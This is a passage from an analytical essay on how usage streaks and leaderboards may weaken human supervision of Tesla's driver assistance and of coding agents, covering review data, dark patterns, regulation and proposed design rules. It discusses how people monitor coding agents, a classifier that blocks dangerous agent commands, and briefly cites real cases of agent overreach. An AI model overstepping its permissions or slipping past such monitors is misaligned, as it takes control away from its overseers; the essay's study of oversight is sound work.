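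Ankit Jain, a software founder whom LeadDev interviewed, points to the reviewers' workload. Tokens are cheap to generate, but people have to spend time reviewing the output. Suppose an engineer has five hours a day to check ten changes, which allows 30 minutes for each, and catches 80% of the faulty ones. If one change in five is faulty, 0.4 faulty changes get through each day. Now suppose a leaderboard leads the team to produce 15 changes a day. The engineer has 20 minutes for each, the catch rate falls to 70%, and 0.9 faulty changes get through. A 50% increase in changes has more than doubled the number of missed faults. The catch rates are invented, but misses rise faster than the number of changes whenever having less time for each change lowers the catch rate.

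*Tokenmaxxing* (2026), an article from the engineering analytics vendor Faros AI, draws on data from 22,000 developers. It reports that, with heavy AI adoption, median review time rose fivefold and 31% more changes were merged without any review. These figures are weak evidence that usage leaderboards harm code review. A content marketer wrote the article for Faros, which sells tools to manage the problem, and it doesn't explain how the comparison accounts for other differences between teams. It also reports that developers completed 34% more tasks. If the number of changes grew about as much, a 31% rise in unreviewed changes would leave their share roughly unchanged. The figures also concern heavy AI use in general, and the article doesn't separate teams with leaderboards from teams without them.

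Replacing tokens with another measure of volume wouldn't necessarily help reviewers. Scott Wu, whose company Cognition sells a coding agent, told an interviewer that employers should rank engineers by their output. If output means finished changes, an engineer could climb that ranking by approving changes faster.

### From approving each step to stopping the agent

There is much more data on whether heavy users supervise worse. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for permission before it ran a command or edited a file. Users could approve each request or let the agent proceed without asking.

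Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how this changes with experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share exceeded 40%. Over a similar range of experience, users went from interrupting the agent in 5% of turns to about 9%. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops, usually less than a minute later.)

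Anthropic argues that experienced users supervise differently, watching the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong instead of approving each step. If so, more automatic approval needn't mean less supervision. The Decoder interprets the same numbers more sceptically, saying that experienced users grant much more freedom without intervening much more often. Both interpretations fit the data, because the intervention rate rose by four percentage points, which nearly doubled it.

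Users sometimes interrupt an agent for reasons other than catching a mistake. In Anthropic's sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some users wanted to do the next step themselves. If experienced users interrupt for similar reasons, they correct the agent in about 3% of turns. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. People who dislike giving an agent much autonomy may also have quit long before session 750.

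The number of interventions is as ambiguous for coding agents as it is for cars. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average fell from 5.4 per session to 3.3 between August and December 2025. The agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled over the same period, so better work by the agent probably accounts for at least part of the fall. Claude itself judged which sessions had succeeded, so the success rate isn't a fully independent measure. Tesla hasn't published a comparable measure for its drivers.

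Step-by-step approval is a poor safeguard. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission requests, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97% by August 2026. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were safe. Users rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed, so they do object to some proposals, although rejecting a plan is also a normal way to refine a request.

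To test whether people notice dangerous requests, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, it replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) caught the command and refused it. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The drop looks like a vigilance decrement, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Those who had got through 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest. The testers were also working on code that wasn't theirs, and a mistake would have had no consequences for them.

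Anthropic ran the experiment to support a product decision. Its "auto mode" replaces the approval requests with a classifier, a model that checks each action and blocks dangerous ones. The classifier blocked 89.0% of the same commands. The testers stopped only six that it would have allowed, so adding the human approver would have raised the catch rate to 89.6%. In an earlier and much smaller test on 52 real cases of overreach by the agent, the classifier blocked only 83%. In the article on that test, Anthropic warns that auto mode isn't a substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

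Since August 14, 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several paid plans have started in auto mode unless the user chose otherwise. Cursor, which sells a rival tool with a similar review mode, says about 7% of chats in that mode interrupt the user.

These results strengthen the case for moving from approving each command to watching the agent work. A user who gives up a check that catches one dangerous command in seven loses little, and can give that attention to plans and finished work instead. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), an exploratory study of developers, likewise finds that oversight begins when they configure the agent and plan the task, and continues as they verify its work. *Hedwig* (2026) surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents, and 11 preferred to check in at key milestones.

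But interruption only works if someone is watching the agent. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of AI. One scrolled through YouTube while a coding agent worked. Another gave the agent a prompt, did something else, and came back to see what it had built. In Anthropic's data, people like this look the same as attentive users who saw no reason to step in. A leaderboard that rewards running many agents at once would make close watching harder, though nobody seems to have measured how often people interrupt agents under one.

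### Who reads the finished change

A user who ignored the agent while it worked can still review the result. Developers usually submit a change as a pull request, which other people can examine before someone merges it into the shared code. Several groups have measured how often people review changes written by agents, and their results vary widely.

Amplifying's *Coding Agents Index* (2026) found that 54.5% of 268 agent-written changes had no human reviewer, with a margin of error of about six percentage points either way. The changes were merged between July 16 and August 14, 2026, in public projects with an organisation behind them or at least ten stars, GitHub's version of a bookmark. Amplifying counts only reviewers other than the author, so a change would count as unreviewed even if an engineer read every line before merging it under their own name. The sample excludes private company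 code, where most leaderboards operated.

By contrast, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that the share of merged agent-written changes with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 towards about 14% by early 2026, roughly the rate for human-written changes. If using agents made people careless, the share should have risen as agents spread. But in 40.1% of cases, the only person who examined an agent's change was the developer who had assigned the work to it. The equivalent figure for human-written changes was 21.5%.

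The 14% and the 40.1% add up to about 54%, almost exactly Amplifying's figure. The match may be a coincidence, since the samples and periods differ and the two numbers may not be percentages of the same total. Still, the main disagreement could well be about whether the person who gave the agent its task counts as a reviewer. Agarwal and colleagues found that this choice alone determines whether independent review of agent-written code is more or less common than review of human-written code.

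Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, counted the reviews of 33,596 agent-written pull requests in projects with at least 100 stars, and 61% had none. They also compared agent-written and human-written changes within the same projects. There, 71% of agent-written changes received a review, slightly more than the 65% for human-written ones, but AI reviewers supplied most of them. Their counts can also show how often any person took part:

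| Sample | Who counts as a reviewer | Changes with no human reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Amplifying, agent-written and merged | Anyone but the author | 54.5% |
| Agarwal and colleagues, agent-written and merged, early 2026 | Apparently includes the developer who ran the agent | About 14% |
| Duma and colleagues, all agent-written | Any person who left a review | 84% |
| Duma and colleagues, agent-written, in projects with both kinds | Any person who left a review | 70% |
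| Duma and colleagues, human-written, in the same projects | Any person who left a review | 69% |

In projects with both agent-written and human-written changes, people took part in reviewing the two almost equally often. However, about a quarter of human comments on agent-written changes were instructions to an AI agent, such as telling it to fix a failed check, compared with under 2% on human-written changes. Some of these instructions may be good supervision, since a person has to notice a fault before telling an agent to fix it, but a person can also type "fix this" after a failed test without reading any code.

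*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) tracked 400 individual reviewers over time, which comes closer to measuring the effect of use. Across 11,429 reviews of agent-written code, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points as they gained experience, and they left 22% fewer comments on specific lines. Approval of human-written code fell in the same projects, so reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general.

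The study concludes that reviewers grew habituated, but approval would also rise if the agents' work improved, for example because each reviewer learned to give better instructions. The code changes didn't get smaller over time, so size doesn't explain the rise, but size is also a poor guide to quality. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) found the same rise in approval for 65% of reviewers, after adjusting for the calendar date. Its researchers had also predicted that comments would become more perfunctory as people began rubber-stamping, but they didn't find this. People don't always give agent-written code less attention. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code took 11.8% more rounds of review than human-written code, though that could also mean it needed more fixing.

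### Whether reviewers find the faults

Approval rates and comment counts measure a reviewer's activity, but an active reviewer can still miss bugs. Dissanayake and colleagues tested this with 36 people who completed programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly failed its checks, and sometimes passed them despite a silent defect.

Participants readily found faults that came with a visible failure, but they often missed silent ones while feeling highly confident. Some ran generic checks that couldn't have revealed the defect, and others saw evidence of it and misread it. The experiment provides direct evidence about people supervising an agent, although it had no leaderboard or other reward. It also didn't include human-written code for comparison, so people may miss silent defects in a colleague's work just as often.

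The result suggests that reviewers are likely to miss the faults that capable agents leave in their code. An agent that runs the tests and keeps working until they pass removes the visible failures, which are the ones people catch. The remaining faults are harder to find and produce no warning. In the *Hedwig* survey, 13 of the 21 experienced users cited subtle bugs that pass review as a concern, more than cited any other issue.

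Reviewers don't seem to adjust much for whether the author of the code used AI. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) asked 447 Microsoft engineers to review four pieces of code, labelled as written with or without AI. The AI label changed neither their ratings of the code nor the number of comments they left. But they rated the same code lower when it was labelled as a junior colleague's work.

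Three of the four pieces of code contained planted bugs, but the researchers analysed ratings and comment counts, not how many bugs each engineer found. Some engineers left no comments even on code with bugs, and the researchers began requiring at least one. The engineers were judging code that a named person had submitted with AI's help, rather than supervising an agent that did the whole job.

Adding an AI as a second reviewer may help less than it appears to. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled study in which expert developers received AI-written reviews. They found more minor issues but no additional severe ones, and they saved no time. The reviews drew their attention to what the AI had noticed. The study doesn't show how many severe faults get through when an AI is the only reviewer, as it was for 59% of the reviewed agent-written changes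 in Duma and colleagues' full sample.

### How reviewing code differs from supervising a car

A reviewer has time to think, and software is unusually easy to check because people can run it, compare versions and undo most changes. A second reviewer can also catch what the first missed. If the first finds 70% of faults and the second finds half of the rest, 15% get through. But if each relies on the other, so that the first finds 40% and the second finds 40% of the rest, 36% get through, which is more than the 30% one careful reviewer would miss alone.

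The takeover rule also applies differently to code review, because reading a change properly might take half an hour, whereas tapping a brake takes almost no effort. If the nuisance of reading is 30 units instead of 1, a reward worth 2 raises the threshold for reading by only 7%, whereas it tripled the driver's threshold. Confetti would therefore matter less to a reviewer. But a Salesforce engineer who falls below the minimum spend, or a Meta employee who believes that token counts affect layoffs, has much more at stake than a badge. If avoiding that risk is worth 30 units, the threshold doubles.

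Reviewers also learn from their mistakes more slowly than drivers do, because bugs can stay hidden for months. Until a bug surfaces, a hurried approval looks the same as a careful one, and by the time it does, the reviewer may have moved to another team. Companies can give reviewers faster feedback by planting faults in the code and revealing them straight after the review, as airports do with false images of weapons in X-ray scans.

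Leaderboards and badges also differ in who sets the reward and why they might withdraw it. An employer pays for both the tokens and the outages, so it has a financial reason to end a leaderboard that increases either. Tesla pays almost nothing for a badge, and other road users share the risk of a late takeover. But token bills arrive every month and are much easier to see than missed faults, so an employer may cut token spending and neglect code review. Uber's $1,500 cap limits what engineers can spend on agents but doesn't give anyone more time to read the code.

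## Whether usage streaks are dark patterns, and which laws apply

A badge costs Tesla almost nothing, so pressure to drop it would have to come from owners, regulators or courts. Critics have compared Tesla's streaks to the techniques apps use to keep people hooked, and several laws restrict such techniques as dark patterns. The term "dark pattern" fits the day streak better than the intervention-free counter, even though the counter is more likely to delay a takeover.

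### How researchers define a dark pattern

Harry Brignull, a designer, introduced the term "dark pattern" in 2010. Researchers agree that a dark pattern pushes users towards choices that are bad for them, but not on whether it must deceive them. *SusBench* (2025), a test of whether AI agents fall for such designs, uses a definition that covers only designs that mislead. *User Perceptions of Deceptive In-Vehicle Infotainment User Interfaces* (MohajerAnsari, Aideyan and colleagues, 2026) also includes designs that steer or pressure people. A streak counter shows a true number, so only the broader definition could easily cover it.

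*Dark Patterns in Indian Quick Commerce Apps* (2026) contrasts dark patterns with nudges, which guide people towards beneficial choices without restricting their options. By that standard, a streak for wearing a seatbelt is a nudge. A streak for not taking over would also be a nudge if it prevented only needless takeovers, but drivers can't tell at the time which takeovers are needless.

Some researchers also consider intent. The 2026 review *Deceptive Patterns as a Sociotechnical Phenomenon* distinguishes designs that exploit users on purpose from "anti-patterns", which result from a designer's inexperience. Tesla's release notes don't explain why it built the counter, so its intent can only be inferred.

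*Playful but Persuasive* (2025) summarises a hierarchy of 64 types of dark pattern, which Gray and colleagues built by merging ten competing lists. At the top are five strategies: hiding information (sneaking), making an action needlessly hard (obstruction), slanting how choices look (interface interference), requiring an unwanted step (forced action), and exploiting social pressure or mental biases (social engineering). The hierarchy lists gamification under forced action, but that entry covers services that people must use repeatedly to get access to something, and Tesla's streaks don't unlock anything.

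The day streak is closer to "playing by appointment", a design in which players have to turn up at set times or lose out. José Zagal and colleagues included it in their 2013 catalogue of manipulative game designs.

*Dark Patterns at Scale* (2019), a study of about 11,000 shopping sites by Mathur and colleagues, describes dark patterns by five traits: they may burden one choice more than another, conceal how they influence people, create false beliefs, withhold information or remove options. According to *A Comparative Study of How People With and Without ADHD Recognise* (2025), later work added a sixth trait to cover manipulative games.

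### Dark patterns in experiments and in cars

The best-known experiment, by Luguri and Strahilevitz, offered people a data-protection plan of doubtful value. Compared with people who saw a neutral offer, those who saw mild dark patterns were more than twice as likely to sign up, and those who saw aggressive ones were almost four times as likely. *SusBench* adds that less educated people were more susceptible. The experiment is only an analogy for streaks, because participants made a single decision about a service, and the designs tricked them, hid information or made refusing harder.

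MohajerAnsari and colleagues carried out the first systematic search for dark patterns in the Android software built into cars. Twenty-six researchers examined systems from Honda, Volvo, GM and Polestar and recorded 65 examples of 17 types. The most common were options the maker had preselected (13 examples) and consent screens with no way to decline (12). In Honda's system, drivers who turn off data sharing to protect their privacy also lose a safety feature, automatic collision notification.

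None of the 17 types was a streak. That is weak evidence about the industry, because the researchers examined software from April 2025 and didn't include Tesla's.

MohajerAnsari and colleagues counted an example as a dark pattern if it made protecting privacy harder while making it easier for the carmaker to collect data or keep customers. They excluded designs that were merely clumsy.

In a separate study, 49 people rated clips of dark patterns in cars and online shops before and after a short tutorial. Before the tutorial, they rated the car clips more favourably than the shop clips on ten of eleven attitudes, but most of that difference disappeared afterwards. Subtler designs also aroused less suspicion. Car owners may therefore be slow to question a cheerful confetti animation, though the study didn't test one.

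### A total, a day streak and an intervention-free counter

A usage total is hard to call a dark pattern, because an owner who drives by hand loses nothing already earned, and the figure helps anyone deciding whether to keep a $99 subscription. However, it can leave out how often the driver took over, and some owners may aim for 100 if usage is shown as a percentage.

The day streak has more in common with known dark patterns. An owner who skips a day loses the whole streak, and someone who uses FSD every day is presumably less likely to cancel. The app that displays the streak also sells the subscription. In the streak's favour, the rule is easy to understand, the loss is only a number, and some people enjoy keeping a streak going. The streak can reasonably be called a mild dark pattern under the broad definition, but not under one that requires deception.

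The intervention-free counter adds friction to a protective act, much like the examples that MohajerAnsari and colleagues kept, though here the act protects safety rather than privacy. Tesla also benefits from long streaks, which it has used as publicity. But the brake works exactly as before, Tesla tells drivers to stay attentive, and nearly every driver would rather lose a streak than crash. The counter gives drivers something to lose by taking over but doesn't make taking over physically harder, so it isn't obstruction in the usual sense.

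| Question | Usage total | Day streak | Intervention-free counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which choice does it penalise? | None | A day without FSD | A takeover |
| Is the figure false? | No | No | No, but people can mistake it for proof of reliability |
| What does it leave out? | Takeovers | Takeovers, on the more usual definition | Why the driver took over, and faults the driver tolerated |
| How might Tesla gain? | Slightly, if owners aim for a higher percentage | Fewer cancelled subscriptions | Publicity and loyal users |
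| Who might it harm? | Hardly anyone | Mainly the owner, but also others if it encourages use in bad conditions | The driver and other road users |

### Harm to people outside the car

Most definitions of dark patterns are based on whether a design works against the user. This makes sense for an unwanted subscription, which mainly costs the subscriber, but a driver who takes over from the automation too late can injure a cyclist who doesn't use the system.

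Suppose a failure would cause a loss of 1,000, split equally between the driver and a cyclist. For the driver, the nuisance of taking over is a loss of 1, and ending a streak is a loss of 2. If the chance of failure is 0.4%, the driver's expected loss from waiting is 2 (0.4% of 500). Without a streak, the driver takes over, because the loss is only 1. With a streak, the loss from taking over is 3, so a driver who considers only their own losses will wait. But waiting also gives the cyclist an expected loss of 2, so the total is 4, which is worse than the 3 from taking over.

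Nobody has deceived this driver, who has made the better choice by their own standards, so nothing is wrong under a definition based on harm to the user. That definition leaves out the cyclist. One could argue that satisfying the wish to protect a streak isn't really in the driver's interest, because the counter created that wish. Every game also creates the wishes it satisfies, though, and this argument still considers only the driver's interest and not the cyclist's.

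*What Makes a Dark Pattern... Dark?* (Mathur, Mayer and Kshirsagar, 2021) proposes collective welfare as one ground for judging a design, alongside the user's welfare and autonomy. Its concerns about collective welfare include competition and trust in markets, but the same reasoning could extend to physical risk.

### What UN Regulation No. 171 requires

Vehicle-safety law exists partly to protect other road users. In Europe, the main rules for Level 2 driver assistance are in UN Regulation No. 171, which doesn't apply in the United States. The original text, published in the Official Journal of the European Union as *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), requires systems to be "designed to ensure the driver remains engaged with the driving task". Carmakers must also have strategies to "avoid driver overreliance" and must guard against "reasonably foreseeable misuse".

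An authority could argue that a counter that resets at every takeover breaches these duties. But carmakers show that they are preventing overreliance by meeting more detailed rules on information, monitoring and warnings, and those rules don't mention rewards. One rule requires messages to be "designed to avoid driver overreliance or misuse", but only messages about manoeuvres that the car proposes or starts itself.

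The regulation requires carmakers to list and explain all of a system's messages and signals in their documentation. If a streak display counts as a message or signal, the approval authority should have a description of it. The regulation also doesn't count the dashboard or instrument panel among the places a driver needs to look, so above 10 km/h the system would have to warn a driver who looked at a streak there for five seconds.

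Under a separate rule, the materials carmakers give customers must not "mislead the customer about the capabilities and limits of the system". According to the introduction, carmakers also should not use marketing terms that national authorities have deemed misleading.

Tesla's system doesn't meet all the requirements of Regulation 171, so it entered Europe through Article 39 of the EU's vehicle-approval law, an exemption procedure for technologies that don't fit the harmonised rules. Tesla requested five exemptions, which would let the car start manoeuvres without hands-on reminders on highways, do the same on other roads, start manoeuvres even when the driver seems inattentive, corner harder, and exceed the detected speed limit to match traffic. None of the five mentions the duty to prevent overreliance or the ban on misleading descriptions, so both should still apply to the European version.

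### The streaks in Tesla's European version

RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, approved Tesla's FSD on April 10, 2026, and owners in the Netherlands began receiving it the next day. Basenor's *Tesla Quietly Adds FSD V14.2.2.5 in Europe* (2026) reports that their cars had a start page showing the percentage of driving done on FSD, a daily streak and the monthly distance in kilometres. It also describes a compulsory tutorial and quiz, which Tesla had not required in its US rollout. Basenor sells accessories and relied on posts on X, so its report is weaker evidence than a release note.

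The Dutch version, 14.2.2.5, was older than the version that introduced the intervention-free counter in the United States, and Tesla doesn't seem to have announced that counter for Europe. The streak reported in the Netherlands therefore rewarded use, and nothing suggests that it reset at a takeover.

In October 2026 Tesla renamed the European system Tesla Assisted Driving. *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Germany's transport ministry had called the old name misleading because the system doesn't take over all of the driving. Tesla offered the new name in talks with the ministry, and the two sides agreed that the car could exceed the speed limit by up to 10%, down from 50% in the version approved in the Netherlands.

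Tesla also tightened driver monitoring after pressure from France, Germany and other countries, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026). The reported changes don't include the streaks, and it is unclear whether Tesla kept the daily streak after the renaming. Lambert describes Tesla's new German web page as mostly the old text with a new name, but that isn't evidence about what the car displays.

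RDW defends its approval mainly by arguing, in its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, that "continuous and strict monitoring" makes the system at least as safe as other driver assistance. That monitoring wouldn't catch an attentive driver who takes over too late because they want to keep a streak.

Member states are due to vote on EU-wide approval on December 15, 2026. Approval requires the support of at least 15 of the 27 countries, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Claims Journal reports that France will vote in favour. A rejection would invalidate the national approvals that the Netherlands and nearly a dozen other countries have granted. Jakobi reports in *Tesla Assisted Driving* that the European Commission has confirmed that the system needs further safety changes before approval.

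The most detailed public objections don't mention streaks either. ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* argues that drivers supervise a system less well the more capable it appears, and that monitoring can't fully prevent this. It also objects that the committee meets in private, with no formal way for safety groups to take part.

An EU-wide approval would oblige the Commission to seek matching changes to Regulation 171, which is already under revision. ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* warns that Tesla's system appears to go beyond even the next set of amendments. In May 2026 the UK proposed clarifying when a car must check for driver disengagement before a manoeuvre, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules. A country could propose a rule on rewards in the same process. No authority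 in Europe or the United States appears to have addressed the streaks.

### A misleading name and a true count

Authorities have paid much more attention to what Tesla calls its systems. California's Department of Motor Vehicles announced in *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) that Tesla had used "autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" misleadingly in its marketing. According to heise online's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*, Tesla changed its wording by February 17, 2026, and avoided losing its licences to make or sell cars, but it is challenging the ruling in court.

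Courts don't always agree that such names mislead. A German competition body tried to ban the Autopilot name, but Tesla reportedly won the lawsuit (Loveday, 2022, *Tesla Reportedly Wins Autopilot & FSD Marketing Lawsuit In Germany*).

These cases depend on whether a name misleads buyers about what the car can do. A streak can be accurate and still discourage drivers from taking over, so a company could comply with every ruling on names and keep its counter. Tesla could also rename the counter "Assisted kilometres since takeover" without changing the incentive.

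The two kinds of rule overlap if a company uses streaks as evidence of what its product can do. For example, if a carmaker advertised a 10,000-mile streak as proof that its car needs no supervision, an authority could object to the advertisement as misleading, rather than to the streak's reset.

### EU consumer law and the AI Act

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans practices that fall short of professional diligence and materially distort consumers' economic behaviour, including decisions about whether to buy, pay for or "retain" a product. The day streak fits this fairly well if it keeps people subscribed. The directive is poorly suited to the intervention-free counter, because braking for a cyclist is not an economic decision in any ordinary sense. The Commission's guidance interprets such decisions broadly and includes continuing to use a service. That might cover leaving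 FSD on, but covering a takeover would require an even broader reading.

The EU's Digital Services Act bans manipulative interfaces more directly, but it covers only online platforms such as marketplaces and social networks, not a car's own screen.

The Commission also plans a Digital Fairness Act to deal with dark patterns and addictive design. Its work programme scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on a text, so the act imposes no duties in December 2026.

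Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, the closest thing to a general rule on supervision, requires makers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Supervisors must be able to stay aware of the risk of "over-relying" on a system's output, and to override that output or stop the system. A reward for never overriding a high-risk system would conflict with the article's purpose, even if the stop button still worked.

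The duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027, for uses that the act lists, such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products.

Even then, Article 14 won't apply directly to Tesla's cars. The act leaves vehicles largely to vehicle-approval law and requires the Commission to take the act's requirements into account when writing new rules there. An ordinary coding agent doesn't become high-risk by writing software. If an employer used an AI system to evaluate staff by their scores on a token leaderboard, that could raise other questions, but they would concern the treatment of workers more than the quality of code review.

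Another part of the AI Act, already in force, bans certain manipulative AI techniques that cause significant harm to the person they influence or to "another person", which would include the cyclist. But for the ban to apply, a court would have to accept that a mileage counter, which does simple arithmetic, was part of an AI system, that it was manipulative, and that the act's limits on vehicles didn't exclude it.

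### China

China regulates Level 2 systems as "combined driver assistance". In April 2025 its industry ministry told carmakers not to exaggerate what these systems can do. That September it published a draft mandatory safety standard, planned to take effect in 2027, that would require cars to monitor whether drivers have their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road. Neither measure addresses rewards for using the system. The measures matter to Tesla because, according to Claims Journal, it began sending its driver-assistance system to some cars in China on December 4, 2026.

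### US consumer protection and vehicle safety

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices. *Deception at Scale* (2025) notes that the FTC has published a staff report with many examples of dark patterns, and that California's privacy law bans using them to obtain consent. A driver doesn't give consent by leaving the automation on, so the California ban has little to do with streaks.

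Deception would be hard to prove if the counter is accurate. An unfairness claim is more promising because it doesn't require a false statement. The FTC has to show that a practice causes or is likely to cause "substantial injury to consumers", that consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury, and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh it. Tesla could reply that drivers can avoid any injury by ignoring the counter and taking over.

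A cyclist can't avoid the risk that way, but may not count as a consumer of Tesla's product. The FTC has some room to argue otherwise, since it has protected people who were secretly tracked with phone-monitoring apps, even though they weren't the apps' customers. It would still need evidence that injury is likely.

US vehicle-safety law is a better fit, because it defines safety as protecting "the public" from unreasonable risk. NHTSA could ask whether a counter makes foreseeable misuse more likely, without deciding whether it is a dark pattern or whether the driver agreed to the risk. It asked the same question about Autopilot's design before Tesla's December 2023 recall over weak safeguards. That recall changed warnings and monitoring, so extending the reasoning to a reward would be new. NHTSA would first need takeover data from cars with and without the counter.

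## Design rules for supervised products and a trial that would test them

Nobody has published takeover data from cars with and without the counter, so for now designers have to rely on weaker evidence. That evidence supports six rules, some better than others, but nobody has tested them together on a supervised product.

### Six rules for rewards and usage figures

People should never lose a reward for intervening. The rule should cover unjustified interventions too, because a driver can't tell at the time which ones are justified. It rests mostly on inference from the takeover threshold, with an analogy from IIHS's survey about shared steering. Most owners in that survey believed that their car let them share the steering, whether or not it did. Yet their answers about stepping in varied with how the car actually behaved, so a small penalty may discourage drivers from intervening even if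 they couldn't describe it. A company that adopts this rule gives up one way to discourage needless takeovers, some of which are dangerous.

Usage figures should appear after the task, not during it. A driver who can't see "980 miles" on the screen has less reason to hesitate before braking, and no reason to look away from the road to check the figure. The second phone trial sent drivers their scores on Monday evenings and still changed their behaviour, but it didn't compare this with live scores, so it supports this rule only by analogy. Delaying the figures takes almost no effort, but it leaves part of the problem in place, because a driver can protect a streak without seeing it.

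Products should reward people for catching a machine's errors, not for tolerating them. No trial has shown that doing this makes people better at catching errors. Airports measure how well screeners catch threats by showing them false images of weapons, but that supports the rule by analogy at best. The main difficulty is that someone has to know which errors were there to catch. The reward also has to account for false alarms, or people will report everything.

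Employers should keep usage targets out of staff appraisals. This rule has the best causal evidence, though that evidence is about waste, not supervision. When the Chinese medical-device company halved its quota, most of the queries that disappeared were junk. The drawback is slower adoption, since the quota did get many people to try the assistant. Conaway reports that about 30% of developers have little or no trust in AI's output, and some of them may never try it without a push. Training time without a penalty might be enough, but the quota study didn't test that.

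Any usage figure should appear next to a measure of supervision. Conaway suggests cost per accepted change and the rate at which teams have to rework code. Salesforce now counts completed pieces of work as well as tokens, but this doesn't satisfy the rule because the work may have been completed without anyone reading it. Tesla doesn't seem to have a suitable measure for drivers. Its Safety Score predicts collisions per million miles driven without FSD, so it rates driving rather than supervision. The rule is based on inference, and a poor measure of supervision could do harm if managers trusted it.

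Finally, companies should describe a system's reliability with fleet data, not one person's streak. The support for this rule is mathematical, since 1,000 clean miles don't rule out a car that needs help every 333 miles on average. Fleet data can also show people where to watch. In Tesla's tests on fixed routes in six European cities, FSD passed 99.9% of the tests of yielding to cyclists but 98.9% of the 6,974 roundabout tests, so it failed about one roundabout in 90. None of the failures was safety-critical, and American roundabouts may differ, but a driver could still use the figure. The drawback for the company is that it has to publish its weak points. It should also publish how often drivers had to step in, because a crash rate alone reflects the drivers' corrections as well as the system's driving, and could encourage people to relax.

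### What existing guidance leaves out

Published guidance does more to protect people's ability to step in than their willingness. RDW explains that sensors track where the driver is looking and check that their hands are free to steer. The UN regulation on driver assistance and the EU's AI Act likewise deal with engagement, overreliance and the means to override. A driver can satisfy all of these checks and still take over too late because they want to keep a streak. IIHS comes closest to protecting willingness, because its ratings favour systems that keep working when the driver steers a little.

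For software teams, Conaway writes that "company-wide aggregates are meaningless, and individual scores are harmful", and suggests measuring token use by team, application or use case. Fleet averages are still useful for cars, because cars with the same software do roughly the same job and their average describes that software. A company's token total mixes payroll code, prototypes and idle questions, so it doesn't describe any particular kind of work. Conaway also sees some value in a dashboard that everyone can view. The six rules allow that, provided nobody's job depends on the ranking.

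### Redesigning the intervention-free counter

While the car is moving, the redesigned main screen shows whether FSD is on, what the car has detected, and any attention warnings, but no usage statistics. The redesign also removes the longest streak and the badges at 250, 500, 1,000 and 5,000 miles.

Once the car is in Park, the driver can open a trip summary with the distance on FSD and a map of takeovers. The map also marks places where many other drivers take over, to help the driver prepare for the next trip. The driver can give a reason for each takeover or skip the question. The list of reasons again includes "Preference" and "Discomfort", and adds "I wasn't sure". Drivers may have forgotten the details by then, but the app could show them the dashcam clip. Dashcam clips on owners' phones already include speed, steering angle and whether the car was driving itself, according to Tesla-Info's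 *Tesla Software Release 2026.14.3* (2026).

For longer periods, the app shows the number of takeovers in the last 5,000 miles, without a target or a comparison with other owners. One more takeover might raise the count from 9 to 10, whereas today it can erase a 980-mile streak. Owners could still use their phones to share their total distance, but not how rarely they took over.

If Tesla wants to celebrate something, it could count weeks without an escalated attention warning. Takeovers wouldn't affect the count. A week without FSD would pause it, so owners wouldn't need to turn the system on just to preserve their count.

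A simpler fix would be to keep the streak and excuse justified takeovers, but this works badly. If g is the chance that Tesla excuses a takeover, the driver steps in when

p > (c + (1 − g) × s)/L.

Suppose Tesla excuses a takeover only when its analysis finds that the car would have failed. Then g equals p, which was 0.2% in the doubtful situations. With c = 1, s = 2 and L = 1,000, the threshold is still almost exactly 0.3%, so the driver hesitates as much as before. If Tesla instead lets drivers excuse themselves by choosing "Critical" from the menu, many will choose it every time, and Tesla will lose the information the menu was meant to collect.

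The redesign could fail if some owners treat a low number of takeovers as an achievement and avoid taking over to keep it low. If a test shows this, Tesla should remove the number and keep only the map. Enthusiasts could also keep using outside trackers and posting their streaks. Tesla can't prevent that, but it can stop publicising the streaks.

Drivers could game the attention count by covering the camera, so the car should treat a covered camera as a lapse. They could also protect the count by switching FSD off to read a message, so the camera should keep checking for phones for a minute or so after each takeover. Neither precaution catches someone who stares at the road while thinking about something else. A driver whose glasses interfere with the camera might lose a count despite paying attention, which is another reason to keep the reward small.

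### A team dashboard with seeded errors

The redesigned dashboard for coding agents reports on teams and projects. It has no ranking of individuals, and managers don't use it in appraisals.

| Figure | What it is for | How a team could game it |
|---|---|---|
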